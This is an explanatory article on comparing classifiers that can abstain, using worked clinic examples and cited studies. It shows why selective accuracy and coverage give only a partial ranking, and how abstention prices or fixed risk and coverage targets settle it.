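# Comparing classifiers that can abstain: why accuracy on answered inputs and coverage do not give a ranking

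## What is an abstaining classifier, and which two numbers describe it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scanned mark as one of the ten digits, or a photograph of a retina as "diseased" or "healthy". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when it does little better than guess. An abstaining classifier, also called a selective classifier or a classifier with a reject option, can decline to answer. Researchers usually judge it by its selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on the inputs it answers, and its coverage, which is the share of all inputs it answers. Declining more of the hard cases tends to raise selective accuracy and always lowers coverage. One abstaining classifier may therefore have higher selective accuracy than another but lower coverage, and anyone comparing them must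 then decide which is better.

A classifier that can abstain can be useful, for example, in a clinic that screens retinal photographs by computer. If the program must always answer, it will classify some patients with faint early lesions as healthy, and nobody will look at their photographs again. If it may abstain, the doubtful photographs go to an eye doctor, who spends a few minutes on each. This is worthwhile when the doctor receives a good part of the photographs the program would have got wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists as one benefit that people need to step in for only a small number of cases.

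The doctor is one of several possible fallbacks. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applications, where a wrong score means lost money or an unjust refusal. The bank can pass difficult applications to a human banker or to a more complex model that uses additional, costlier data. A withheld prediction can also remain useful. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that a laboratory identifying molecules from mass spectra can keep the withheld prediction as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine.

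### How a classifier decides when to answer

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) write an abstaining classifier as a pair (f, π), where f is the base classifier and π is the abstention mechanism. The base classifier makes a preliminary prediction for the input. The mechanism gives a probability of abstaining, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the user sees the prediction. In the simplest case, the probability is always 0 or 1, so the input alone determines whether the user sees the prediction.

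Most abstention mechanisms compare a confidence score with a threshold. A neural network that classifies images typically ends in a softmax layer, which produces one positive number per class, with the numbers summing to one. The largest can serve as the confidence score. The engineer picks a threshold τ, and the system reveals a prediction only if its score reaches τ. With τ at 0.9, the retina program answers when it gives 0.97 to "healthy" and 0.03 to "diseased", and abstains when it gives 0.62 and 0.38. This method needs only the network's output, so an engineer can add it to a classifier that someone else has already trained.

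The threshold also controls coverage. To answer about 80% of inputs, the engineer runs the classifier on examples held back from training and sets τ at the 20th percentile of the confidence scores. Coverage on new inputs will then be close to 80%, provided they resemble the held-back ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 0.97 need not mean that the classifier is right 97% of the time, as long as predictions with higher scores are right more often than those with lower ones. Each value of τ produces one pair of selective accuracy and coverage, called an operating point.

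Other systems learn when to abstain during training. In one family, which Pugnana and colleagues call learn-to-abstain, the network has an extra output class for "no answer". The training objective gives partial credit for any weight the network puts on that class, so the network can reduce its loss by hedging when the right class is hard to find. SelectiveNet, a network design from 2019, has one branch that predicts the class and another that learns which inputs to accept. Its main training loss weights each error by how strongly the second branch accepts the input, so the classifier specialises in the inputs it will answer. The loss also includes a penalty if coverage falls below a target. *CHASE* (2026) trains its selector on simulated sequences, with the ambiguous ones labelled, so that the system learns to abstain on ambiguous inputs as well as on likely errors.

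After this training, the learned branch or extra class still produces a score that is compared with a threshold. *CHASE* sets the threshold on validation data to bring coverage to 80% or 90%. But some abstention rules use no score. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed one that keeps every candidate classifier consistent with the training data and answers only where all of them agree. They assume that the true rule is among the candidates, and under that assumption the classifier's answers are never wrong. A filter can also reject inputs unlike anything in the training data before the classifier processes them.

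For an evaluator, the most important property of an abstention rule is whether it can be adjusted. With a plain threshold, moving τ gives a new operating point with almost no work. Hendrickx and colleagues note that some abstention rules offer no direct way to set the share of declined inputs, and that a system that learned to classify and abstain together may need complete retraining to change that share. The most restrictive case is a black box, such as a commercial online image-recognition service. The customer sends inputs and receives either a class or a refusal, but cannot inspect the base classifier or the abstention mechanism. A customer who also cannot move the threshold can observe only one operating point.

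### Four groups of inputs, and the measures built on them

Every input falls into one of four groups, according to whether the base classifier's prediction is right and whether the system reveals it. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, built their analysis on this partition. Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, receive the same 1,000 inputs. A answers 600 of them and B answers 800, with these results:

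| Group | Symbol | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered right | r | 570 | 720 |
| Answered wrong | w | 30 | 80 |
| Withheld though right | r′ | unknown | unknown |
| Withheld though wrong | w′ | unknown | unknown |
| Withheld in total | r′ + w′ | 400 | 200 |

With n for the number of all inputs, four measures follow from the counts:

| Measure | Formula | Classifier A | Classifier B |
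|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (r + w) / n | 60% | 80% |
| Selective accuracy | r / (r + w) | 95% | 90% |
| Selective risk | w / (r + w) | 5% | 10% |
| Generalized risk | w / n | 3% | 8% |

Selective accuracy and selective risk add up to one here, so either gives the other. More generally, selective risk is the average loss on answered inputs, which allows some errors to count more than others. Choe and colleagues likewise refer to a selective score, which may be accuracy or another measure, such as the Brier score, that uses all the class probabilities and not just the highest. Coverage and selective risk are also defined for the whole population of inputs, where their true values are unknown and counts from a test set only estimate them.

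Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all inputs, whereas selective risk divides by answered inputs only. Generalized risk therefore equals coverage times selective risk, which for A is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure under this name in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They explain it in terms of "silent failures", errors that pass the threshold and so reach the user undetected. If A were the clinic's program, a patient who has just walked in would face a 3% risk of a silent failure, since the program may still pass her photograph to the doctor. Once she knows that the program has answered, the risk that its answer is wrong is 5%.

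All four measures need only r, w and n, so anyone who has the correct labels and can see the answers can compute them. A developer who can read the base classifier's output can also count r′ and w′ separately, but an outside evaluator sees only their sum. A's 95% accuracy on answered inputs and 60% coverage therefore don't show whether it chose well which 400 inputs to decline. The base classifier might have been wrong on most of them, in which case A abstained with good judgement, or right on most of them, in which case A sent the doctor many photographs it could have handled.

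An outsider therefore cannot calculate some quantities without further assumptions. One is the accuracy the classifier would have had if it had answered every input, (r + r′) / n, which Choe and colleagues set out to estimate from the visible answers. Another is what Condessa and colleagues call classification quality, (r + w′) / n, the share of inputs on which the system either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. If a filter blocks inputs before the base classifier runs, there are no withheld predictions, and r′ and w′ count the right and wrong predictions the classifier would have made.

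### Where the two measures come from

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, considered how a machine should recognise numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents when worn print and electrical noise distort the signal. Chow let the machine either choose a character or reject the signal as ambiguous. One criterion was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints this paper and Chow's better-known successor to it, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

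In Chow's 1970 paper, rejected patterns go to a second scan or to manual inspection. Rejection prevents some errors, but Chow observed that it seldom prevents one error per reject, because the machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly (group r′). The paper derived the best rule for a machine that knows the true probabilities, which is to reject a pattern when its most likely character is not likely enough. It treated the relation between error rate and reject rate, at all levels of rejection, as the complete description of a recognition system's performance.

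The current vocabulary comes largely from El-Yaniv and Wiener, who adopted the term "selective classification" and named the relation the risk-coverage trade-off. They also defined risk differently from Chow. Chow's error rate is the share of all patterns, including rejected ones, that are misclassified, which is the generalized risk in the table above. El-Yaniv and Wiener divide this by coverage to get the selective risk. Classifier A therefore has a 3% error rate and a 40% reject rate in Chow's terms, and a 5% risk at 60% coverage in theirs. Either pair can be calculated from the other, but comparing one system's error rate by Chow's definition with another's selective risk will make the first system look safer than it is.

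Neither number is enough on its own. A system that rejects every input makes no errors, as El-Yaniv and Wiener remark, but is useless. One that answers every input has full coverage, but it is an ordinary classifier with the same error rate it had before it could abstain.

Recent evaluations still report results as pairs of numbers. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) compared three ways of assessing responses in automated job interviews, each of which could withhold a recommendation. The most cautious acted on 71.30% of responses, with a disagreement rate of 1.95% among them. A second acted on 85.19% with 3.80% disagreement, and the third on 92.59% with 4.50%. As with A and B, higher coverage came with a higher disagreement rate on the responses acted on.

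## Why do two numbers not produce a ranking?

In the example above, classifier A has the higher selective accuracy, 95% against 90%, and classifier B has the higher coverage, 80% against 60%. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. Most people would call the dominant classifier better, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Dominance is therefore a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

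### Unranked pairs are common

A higher threshold usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy, so dominance often cannot rank even two settings of the same classifier. The same problem arises between versions of a system. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested several versions of a self-questioning method for language models. One version, Critical, abstained on 11.3% of questions and raised accuracy on the answered ones by 2.73 percentage points over a baseline. Another, Adaptive, abstained on 13.4% and raised accuracy by 2.75 points. Adaptive's accuracy gain was 0.02 points larger, but its coverage was 2.1 points lower, so the paper describes the results as separate profiles "rather than a single ordering".

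Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, called abstaining classifiers "not directly comparable". With ordinary two-class classifiers, a user who knows the cost of each kind of error and the frequency of each class can pick the one with the lowest expected cost. Pietraszek found no such notion of "best" for classifiers that abstain, because someone must first define the trade-off between unclassified cases and the cost of errors. Choe and colleagues make the same point when they call selective score and coverage a two-dimensional metric.

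Classifiers can be ranked by selective accuracy alone, but Hendrickx and colleagues object that this ignores the trade-off with coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of deciding which of the language model Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions to release. One was a filter that used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct, and another was a selector trained separately to predict correctness. At the stricter of two settings, for example, the filter released answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions, both correct. The selector released answers to 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Selective accuracy therefore ranks the filter above the selector, at 100% against 88.7%.

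Adding the two numbers also gives a ranking, but that ranking depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, A gets 95 + 60 = 155 and B gets 90 + 80 = 170, so B ranks first. If accuracy has five times the weight of coverage, A gets 5 × 95 + 60 = 535 and B gets 5 × 90 + 80 = 530, so A ranks first. The 1,000 labelled inputs provide no basis for choosing between these weightings.

Either classifier can be the better choice, depending on where it will be used. Suppose that two clinics read the same test results. In the first, the eye doctor has free hours, so she can easily read the 200 extra photographs that A leaves to her, and the 50 extra wrong answers that B gives are a serious problem. In the second, the only doctor has a six-month waiting list, and every photograph the program can deal with shortens it. The first clinic can reasonably choose A and the second B. A complete ranking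 has to place one above the other, so it must assume how many abstentions are as bad as one error, and that number has to come from outside the data.

### A price for abstaining

The simplest way to write down such a rate is a cost function that assigns 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and ρ, the abstention price, to an abstention. If ρ is 0.1, ten abstentions are as bad as one error. Condessa and colleagues assume that ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ were negative, the best policy would be to refuse every input. If it were above 1, abstaining would be worse than a certain error, so no classifier should ever abstain.

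People often cannot say what value ρ should have. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the cost of rejection is hard to define when it is measured in different physical units from the cost of an error. In the clinic, an error may damage a patient's sight, while an abstention takes up the doctor's time. Comparisons that hold for every value of ρ are therefore useful.

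With r right answers and w wrong ones on n inputs, the number of abstentions is n − r − w, and the total cost is

cost = w + ρ(n − r − w) = (1 − ρ)w + ρ(n − r).

This gives a total penalty of 30 + 400ρ for A and 80 + 200ρ for B. Any classifier's penalty is a straight line when plotted against ρ, and Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, proposed comparing classifiers on a plot of this kind. The line starts at the number of wrong answers when ρ = 0, because abstentions then carry no penalty. It ends at the number of inputs that did not get a right answer when ρ = 1, because an abstention is then as bad as an error. A's line runs from 30 to 430 and B's from 80 to 280. A has the lower penalty when ρ is below 0.25, B has the lower penalty when ρ is above 0.25, and they tie at 0.25.

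### When the price does not matter

Some pairs of classifiers have lines that never cross, and those pairs can be ranked without knowing ρ. On the same inputs, one classifier's loss is no higher than another's at every value of ρ from 0 to 1 exactly when it gives no more wrong answers and no fewer right answers.

To prove this, call the classifiers 1 and 2 and subtract their costs:

cost₁ − cost₂ = (1 − ρ)(w₁ − w₂) + ρ(r₂ − r₁).

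If classifier 1 has no more wrong answers and no fewer right ones than classifier 2, then w₁ − w₂ and r₂ − r₁ are both zero or negative. Their factors, (1 − ρ) and ρ, are never negative for ρ from 0 to 1, so the difference is never positive. Conversely, suppose the difference is never positive in this range. At ρ = 0 it equals w₁ − w₂, so classifier 1 has no more wrong answers. At ρ = 1 it equals r₂ − r₁, so classifier 1 has no fewer right ones.

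Condessa and colleagues list three cases in which two classifiers can be compared without weighing wrong answers against withheld predictions. All three meet this condition, and in each case one count is the same for both classifiers. The table illustrates the cases by comparing B with invented classifiers. B gave 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones and withheld 200 predictions.

| Equal count | Rival's right answers | Rival's wrong answers | Rival's abstentions | Rival's saving over B |
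|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 740 | 60 | 200 | 20 |
| Right answers | 720 | 50 | 230 | 30(1 − ρ) |
| Wrong answers | 760 | 80 | 160 | 40ρ |

If two classifiers abstain equally often, the one with more right answers is better. If they give the same number of right answers, the one that abstains more is better because it gives fewer wrong answers. If they give the same number of wrong answers, the one that abstains less is better. The better classifier's advantage can be zero at one end of the range of possible penalties for abstaining, but it is never negative.

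Condessa and colleagues describe these cases for two abstention mechanisms attached to the same base classifier. But the cost depends only on the counts, so the result also applies to unrelated classifiers tested on the same inputs.

Researchers often set every system to the same coverage so that all of them abstain equally often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods for language models this way. It shows that if two methods start from the same model and answer the same number of questions, one can have a lower selective risk only by refusing more of the questions the model would have got wrong, or by correcting more wrong answers, minus any right answers it makes wrong.

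When two classifiers differ in all three counts (right answers, wrong answers and rejections), which one is better can depend on ρ, the penalty for a rejection. Condessa and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that rejects 20% of its inputs and has a selective accuracy of 62.5%. On 1,000 inputs, it gives 500 right answers and 300 wrong ones. Suppose a rival rejects 30% and answers the other 700. The rival is better at every ρ if its selective accuracy is at least 71.4% (500 or more right answers), and worse at every ρ if it is at most 57.1% (300 or more wrong answers). Between those two accuracies, which classifier is better depends on ρ.

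For classifiers that never abstain, a similar result has long been in use. Evaluators describe a two-class classifier by its true positive rate, the share of diseased eyes that it labels diseased, and its false positive rate, the share of healthy eyes that it labels diseased. Friedel's *On Abstaining Classifiers* (2005) gives the standard proof that a classifier at least as good on both rates never has a higher weighted total of errors, whatever weights the two kinds of error are given. Dominance on two numbers is enough in that setting because each rate has a fixed denominator, the number of diseased or healthy eyes in the test set, so a better rate always means fewer errors.

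Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the inputs a classifier answered, and the number of answered inputs can differ between classifiers. A classifier can therefore have higher selective accuracy than its rival and still make more errors. Even if it also has higher coverage, it may not be better under every choice of penalties for errors and abstentions.

### Where the two orders disagree

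The four classifiers below, each tested on 1,000 inputs, show disagreements in both directions.

| Classifier | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Coverage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 620 | 600 | 20 | 96.8% | 62% | 20 + 380ρ |
| D | 700 | 550 | 150 | 78.6% | 70% | 150 + 300ρ |
| E | 900 | 819 | 81 | 91% | 90% | 81 + 100ρ |
| F | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 50 + 500ρ |

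C has 50 more right answers than D and 130 fewer wrong ones, so its loss is lower at every value of ρ. The gap is 130 − 80ρ, which is never less than 50. Yet C does not dominate D, because D answers 80 more inputs and so has higher coverage. Coverage counts wrong answers the same as right ones, and D's lead in coverage comes entirely from its extra errors.

The experiment by Terven and colleagues contains a real pair of this kind. On 500 questions from another collection, NQ-Open, at the more lenient setting, the filter answered 21.2% with a selective risk of 63.2%, and the selector answered 14.7% with a selective risk of 45.7%. That is 39 right and 67 wrong answers for the filter, and 40 right and about 34 wrong for the selector, averaged over three training runs. The selector's coverage is almost a third lower, but on these figures it is better at every penalty between 0 and 1, and no worse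 at 0 or 1.

A classifier that beats another at every penalty for wrong answers can have lower coverage, but not lower selective accuracy. This is because selective accuracy, r / (r + w), rises with right answers (r) and falls with wrong ones (w). Condessa and colleagues prove the result in an appendix for the cases they consider.

E and F show the opposite disagreement. E dominates F, with 91% against 90% on selective accuracy and 90% against 50% on coverage, but E gives 81 wrong answers where F gives 50. Their total losses are equal when 81 + 100ρ = 50 + 500ρ, which gives ρ = 31/400 = 0.0775. Below that value, F has the lower loss, because its 400 extra abstentions add less to the total than E's 31 extra errors.

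Much smaller differences can produce the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, a version of the method called Grounded dominated Adaptive, with higher average accuracy on answered questions and higher coverage. But Adaptive's rate of wrong answers was 0.02 percentage points lower, so Adaptive would have the lower total penalty if abstentions carried almost no penalty.

The example from Condessa and colleagues also allows such a pair of classifiers. Their classifier rejects 20% of inputs and is 62.5% accurate on the rest. A rival that rejects only 10% and is 65% accurate on the rest is ahead on both numbers, but on 1,000 inputs it gives 315 wrong answers, compared with 300 for theirs. The rival would need 66.7% accuracy to be better regardless of how heavily wrong answers are weighted relative to rejections.

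### What dominance does guarantee

It would be awkward if a classifier that is ahead on both numbers could really be the worse choice. The cost per input shows when this can happen. If c is coverage and s is selective risk, wrong answers make up a share cs of all inputs and abstentions a share 1 − c, so

cost per input = cs + ρ(1 − c) = ρ + c(s − ρ).

The first term, ρ, is the average loss from refusing every input. The second is the change that comes from answering some of them. Each answer replaces an abstention's loss of ρ with an average loss of s. For a fixed s, higher coverage therefore lowers the total if s is below ρ and raises it if s is above ρ.

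Suppose classifier 1 dominates classifier 2, and classifier 2 is at least as good as refusing every input, so that s₂ ≤ ρ. Since s₁ ≤ s₂, each answer from classifier 1 reduces the average loss at least as much, compared with refusing. Since c₁ ≥ c₂, classifier 1 also answers at least as many inputs, so its average loss can't be higher than classifier 2's. Dominance can therefore give the wrong ranking only at values of ρ where classifier 2 is worse than refusing every input.

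F has a selective risk of 10%, so it is worth using only if ρ is above 0.1. For all such values of ρ, E has a lower total loss. The table gives the total loss on 1,000 inputs for four values of ρ.

| Price ρ | E | F | Refusing everything | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86 | 75 | 50 | Refusing everything |
| 0.08 | 89 | 90 | 80 | Refusing everything |
| 0.095 | 90.5 | 97.5 | 95 | E |
| 0.20 | 101 | 150 | 200 | E |

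When the penalty for abstaining is 0.05, F beats E only because it answers less often, and at that penalty abstaining is better than answering. A clinic that really set the penalty this low would switch the program off and send every photograph to the doctor.

Published scores can still contain such reversals, because a benchmark reports a score for every entry, including those that nobody should use. Terven and colleagues give 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the minimum confidence at which the system answers. They show that the average score equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ). This is the formula above with ρ = 1 − τ, rewritten to measure the improvement over abstaining on every input.

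At τ = 0.85 on NQ-Open, the filter released an answer to only one of 500 questions, and that answer was wrong, so its coverage was 0.2% and its selective risk was 100%. The selector was better on both measures, with a coverage of 4.3% and a selective risk of 33.8%, but it scored lower, at −0.00817 against the filter's −0.00170. Refusing every question would have scored 0, higher than either method. One released answer is far too few to judge the filter by, so this result doesn't show which method is better in general.

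On the TriviaQA questions at τ = 0.65, which corresponds to an abstention penalty of 0.35, the filter had a selective risk of 23.0% and was worth using. The selector had a lower risk, 16.2%, and slightly higher coverage, so it dominated the filter. It also had the better score, 0.077 against 0.048.

Before relying on dominance, an evaluator should therefore check that the dominated classifier is worth using. Friedel's thesis recommends this type of check for abstaining classifiers in general. It defines a classifier's operating range as the costs at which the classifier beats the trivial alternatives. With two classes, these are calling every input positive, calling every input negative, and abstaining on every input.

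If refusing everything is always an option, the two orders can be combined into one. Classifier 2 then matters only at refusal penalties ρ from s₂ to 1, and since the losses are linear in ρ, it is again enough to check the ends of that range. At ρ = s₂, classifier 2 has the same loss as refusing everything, and classifier 1's loss is no higher exactly when its selective risk is no higher than s₂. At ρ = 1, classifier 1's loss is no higher than classifier 2's exactly when it has at least as many right answers. So classifier 1 is at least as good a choice at every penalty if and only if it has at least as high a selective accuracy and at least as many right answers. C passes this test against D, and E passes it against F. A and B remain unranked, because A has the higher selective accuracy and B has 150 more right answers.

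### Errors that do not all cost the same

These results assume that all errors are equally harmful. In the clinic, missing a retina that is about to detach is much worse than sending a healthy patient for an unnecessary appointment. Suppose each of C's 20 errors were as harmful as ten of D's. C's loss would then be 200 + 380ρ and D's would be 150 + 300ρ, so C would go from having the lower loss at every value of ρ to having the higher one, even though the counts of right and wrong answers are unchanged.

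Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *UtilityBench*, a test for language models, around this problem. It has 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. To set the penalties, they showed language models four questions at a time, asked where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences, and turned the choices into a continuous scale. Refusing a question that has no proper answer scores as much as a right answer, while refusing an answerable one carries a penalty. The penalties for wrong answers are only as reliable as the models' judgements, although Lei and colleagues compared some of them with human ratings.

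When losses differ between inputs but every abstention has the same loss, the formula ρ + c(s − ρ) still holds with s as the average loss per answered input. An evaluator who computes selective risk this way can use dominance as before, but counting right and wrong answers is no longer enough. For one classifier to be at least as good as another whatever the individual losses are, it must do at least as well on every input, where a right answer is better than an abstention and an abstention is better than a wrong answer. C fails this condition if it got even one input wrong that D declined.

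## Can a price for abstaining, or a required accuracy or coverage, settle the ranking?

Setting an abstention price ρ gives a complete ranking, because every classifier then has a single total cost. The price also determines when a classifier should answer. Suppose its prediction for a photograph has a chance e of being wrong. An error costs 1, so answering costs e on average, while abstaining costs ρ. The classifier should therefore answer when e is below ρ and abstain when e is above it, which is known as Chow's rule. When e equals ρ, the two choices cost the same, and Franc and colleagues note that the classifier can do either.

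At a price of 0.25, the retina program should answer only when its prediction is more than 75% likely to be right. This rule uses the true chance of error, which nobody knows for a real photograph. A network's softmax output is only an estimate of it. An engineer who knows ρ can instead try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

If the price of abstaining is high enough, a classifier should never abstain. With two classes, a classifier that knows the true probabilities can always choose the likelier class, which is wrong with probability at most 0.5. If every error costs 1, it should therefore always answer when the price of abstaining is above 0.5. Pietraszek extended this limit to errors of unequal cost. If missing a diseased eye costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, abstaining can lower the expected cost only if its price is below (10 × 1) / (10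 + 1), or about 0.91.

### The price at which A and B tie

The cost lines of A and B cross at a price of 0.25. This is the number of errors that B adds, divided by the number of abstentions it saves:

ρ = (80 − 30) / (400 − 200) = 0.25.

This is Chow's rule applied to a group of answers instead of a single one. B's 200 extra answers have an error rate of 25%, so they are worth having if ρ is above 0.25. The 200 is a net figure, since B may have declined some photographs that A answered.

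Condessa and colleagues reach the same price through a measure they call relative optimality, β. It compares a more cautious classifier, 1, with a less cautious one, 0. With a for selective accuracy and d for the share of inputs declined,

β = 2 × [a₁(1 − d₁) − a₀(1 − d₀)] / (d₁ − d₀) + 1, for d₁ above d₀.

The term in square brackets is the change in the share of inputs answered correctly. β is 1 if the extra abstentions remove only wrong answers, which makes this change zero, and −1 if they remove only right answers. For A against B, the bracket is 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.90 × 0.80 = −0.15. Dividing by 0.40 − 0.20 gives −0.75, so β is −0.5. Condessa and colleagues prove that the more cautious classifier has the lower cost exactly when ρ is below (β + 1)/2, which is again 0.25.

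They applied the measure to a benchmark aerial image of 145 × 145 pixels, which had to be sorted into 16 classes of land cover. For each share of rejected pixels, they calculated the price at which rejecting that share stops being better than rejecting nothing. One of their two methods had to repeat its whole computation for each new share. A break-even price suits such a method because calculating it requires only two operating points.

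### The same price as an exam mark

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. If the examiner wants candidates to answer only when they are more than t sure, a suitable scheme gives 1 mark for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. A candidate with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) marks from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

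With t = 1 − ρ, this scheme ranks classifiers just as the cost function does. The total mark is r − w × t/(1 − t), and a little algebra gives

cost = ρ × (n − total mark).

A higher mark therefore always means a lower cost. These are the marks for A and B at three values of t:

| Required confidence t | Price ρ | Marks lost per wrong answer | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 570 − 30 = 540 | 720 − 80 = 640 |
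| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 570 − 90 = 480 | 720 − 240 = 480 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 570 − 270 = 300 | 720 − 720 = 0 |

At t = 0.9, B's selective risk of 10% equals the price for abstaining, so its answers average zero marks and it scores no higher than a classifier that always abstains. Terven and colleagues scored language models with this same scheme, but with every mark multiplied by 1 − t.

### Weighted sums and classification quality

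A weighted sum of selective accuracy and coverage can put classifiers in an order that no price for abstaining reproduces. If accuracy has four times the weight of coverage, A and B tie, since 4 × 95 + 60 and 4 × 90 + 80 both equal 440. A classifier G that answers all 1,000 inputs and gets 860 right has a sum of 4 × 86 + 100 = 444, so it ranks first. Under the cost function, A and B tie only at ρ = 0.25, where each has a cost of 130 and G has a cost of 140, so G ranks last.

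The two orders differ because the cost function multiplies coverage by selective risk, whereas the sum adds its two terms. One extra percentage point of selective accuracy would mean 10 fewer errors for G, which answers 1,000 inputs, but only 6 fewer for A, which answers 600. The sum would change by the same amount for both classifiers.

Classification quality, the share of inputs on which the system either answers correctly or withholds a wrong prediction, corresponds to a price for abstaining when the systems share a base classifier. The total number of errors the base classifier makes, w + w′, is the same under every abstention mechanism, so each wrong answer a mechanism lets through is one fewer that it withholds. Ranking by r + w′ is therefore the same as ranking by r − w, which is the exam scheme that deducts one mark per error, with t = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5.

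Suppose that A and B share a base classifier that is wrong on 150 of the 1,000 inputs. A withholds 120 of those wrong predictions and B withholds 70, so their classification qualities are 69% and 79%. Condessa and colleagues show how to adjust this comparison for other prices ρ. The system that abstains more is better when its quality exceeds the other's by more than (2ρ − 1) times the difference in abstention rates. A abstains more, so it is better when −0.10 exceeds (2ρ − 1) × 0.20, which means ρ is below 0.25.

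A price of one half is high for a clinic, since it makes two referrals to the doctor as bad as one wrong diagnosis. It is also the lowest price at which a two-class classifier that knows the true probabilities never gains by abstaining, so abstaining can never improve its expected classification quality. With more than two classes it can, because the most likely class may have a probability below one half.

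When the base classifiers differ, the measure no longer corresponds to any price for abstaining. If A's base classifier had been wrong on 300 of the 400 inputs that A declined, A's quality would be 87%, above B's 79%. The clinic would see the same answers and refusals as before, and A's quality would have risen only because its base classifier was worse on the inputs it declined.

### Objections to naming a price

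Many people cannot give a value for ρ, partly because errors and abstentions cause different kinds of harm. Pietraszek found in simulations that the abstention costs strongly affected how many inputs a classifier declined, and concluded that the price model is hard to apply when those costs have to be estimated.

The clinic doesn't need an exact price to choose between two given classifiers. It only has to decide whether one wrong answer is worse than four extra photographs for the doctor. An evaluator can report the range of prices over which each option is best. On the test results, refusing everything is best when the price ρ is below 0.05, A is best from 0.05 to 0.25, and B is best above 0.25. A clinic that puts the price between 0.10 and 0.20 can therefore choose A.

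Reporting ranges also helps when users disagree about the price, because an average over users can hide that disagreement. Suppose half the clinics have a price of 0.1 and half have a price of 0.5. Because each classifier's cost is linear in ρ, its average cost over these clinics equals its cost at the average price, 0.3. That is 150 for A and 140 for B, so B is better on average. But A is better for the clinics with the lower price, where its cost is 70 and B's is 100.

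Some abstentions can also cost more than others. A diseased patient may lose sight while waiting for the doctor to review the photograph, whereas a healthy patient loses only time. Pietraszek's cost model allows a separate abstention cost for each class. If the price is 0.3 for diseased eyes and 0.1 for healthy ones, A's 400 abstentions cost between 40 and 120 in total, depending on how many of those eyes were diseased. An evaluator with the correct labels can count the diseased eyes, so the method still works, but it now needs two prices.

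A constant price ρ cannot describe abstentions whose consequences depend on how many came before. The first photographs of the day take the doctor a few minutes each, but once her schedule is full, any more must wait until tomorrow. A limit on the number of abstentions fits this case better.

### Fixing the risk or the coverage

Pietraszek proposed two models that need no abstention price. One minimizes selective risk, the cost of errors per answered input, while requiring a minimum coverage, the share of inputs answered. The other maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk within a permitted limit.

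The required coverage can come from how many declined inputs people can process. If c inputs arrive in the time a person takes to process m, the classifier can decline at most a fraction m/c of them. A clinic that takes 100 photographs a day and has a doctor who can read 30 needs a coverage of at least 70%. B meets this requirement and A does not. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) considers the same situation, where nobody can put a precise cost on an abstention but someone can process declined inputs only so fast.

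A permitted risk suits a clinic that has promised its patients a certain reliability. If the permitted risk is 5%, meaning that at most 5% of answers can be wrong, only A qualifies. At 10%, both qualify, and B ranks higher because it answers more inputs.

The choice of target can therefore decide the winner, as the choice of price can. Lowering the permitted risk from 10% to 9.9% abruptly disqualifies B and makes A the winner. With a price, each classifier's cost changes gradually as the price changes, and the two costs are almost equal near the point where the winner changes. Doing better than the target requires also doesn't improve a classifier's rank. At a permitted risk of 10%, a classifier with 80% coverage and 10% risk beats one with 79% coverage and 1% risk.

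If accuracy and coverage are both fixed, classifiers can be ranked only by something else that varies. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) lets the answer be a set of classes. One threshold determines which inputs the system accepts, and a second determines how many classes it lists for each accepted input. The method aims to meet both the risk target and the coverage target with the smallest average set. For example, a program grading retinal disease might list two adjacent grades when it can't narrow the answer to one. Two systems that meet both targets can be ranked by their average set size.

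### The best classifier is the same, but the rankings differ

Franc and colleagues proved that the price model and the two target models share the same class of optimal strategies. The first of the proof's two steps takes any solution and replaces its predictions with those of the Bayes classifier, which makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss given the true probabilities. The same inputs get answers, so coverage does not change, and selective risk cannot rise.

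The second step is to choose which inputs to answer. If a classifier answers some inputs with a high chance of error and declines others with a lower one, swapping equal amounts of the two reduces the risk without changing coverage. The best rule therefore answers inputs in order of their chance of error, starting with the lowest, and stops at some threshold. If many inputs lie exactly at the threshold, the classifier may need a random draw to answer just enough of them.

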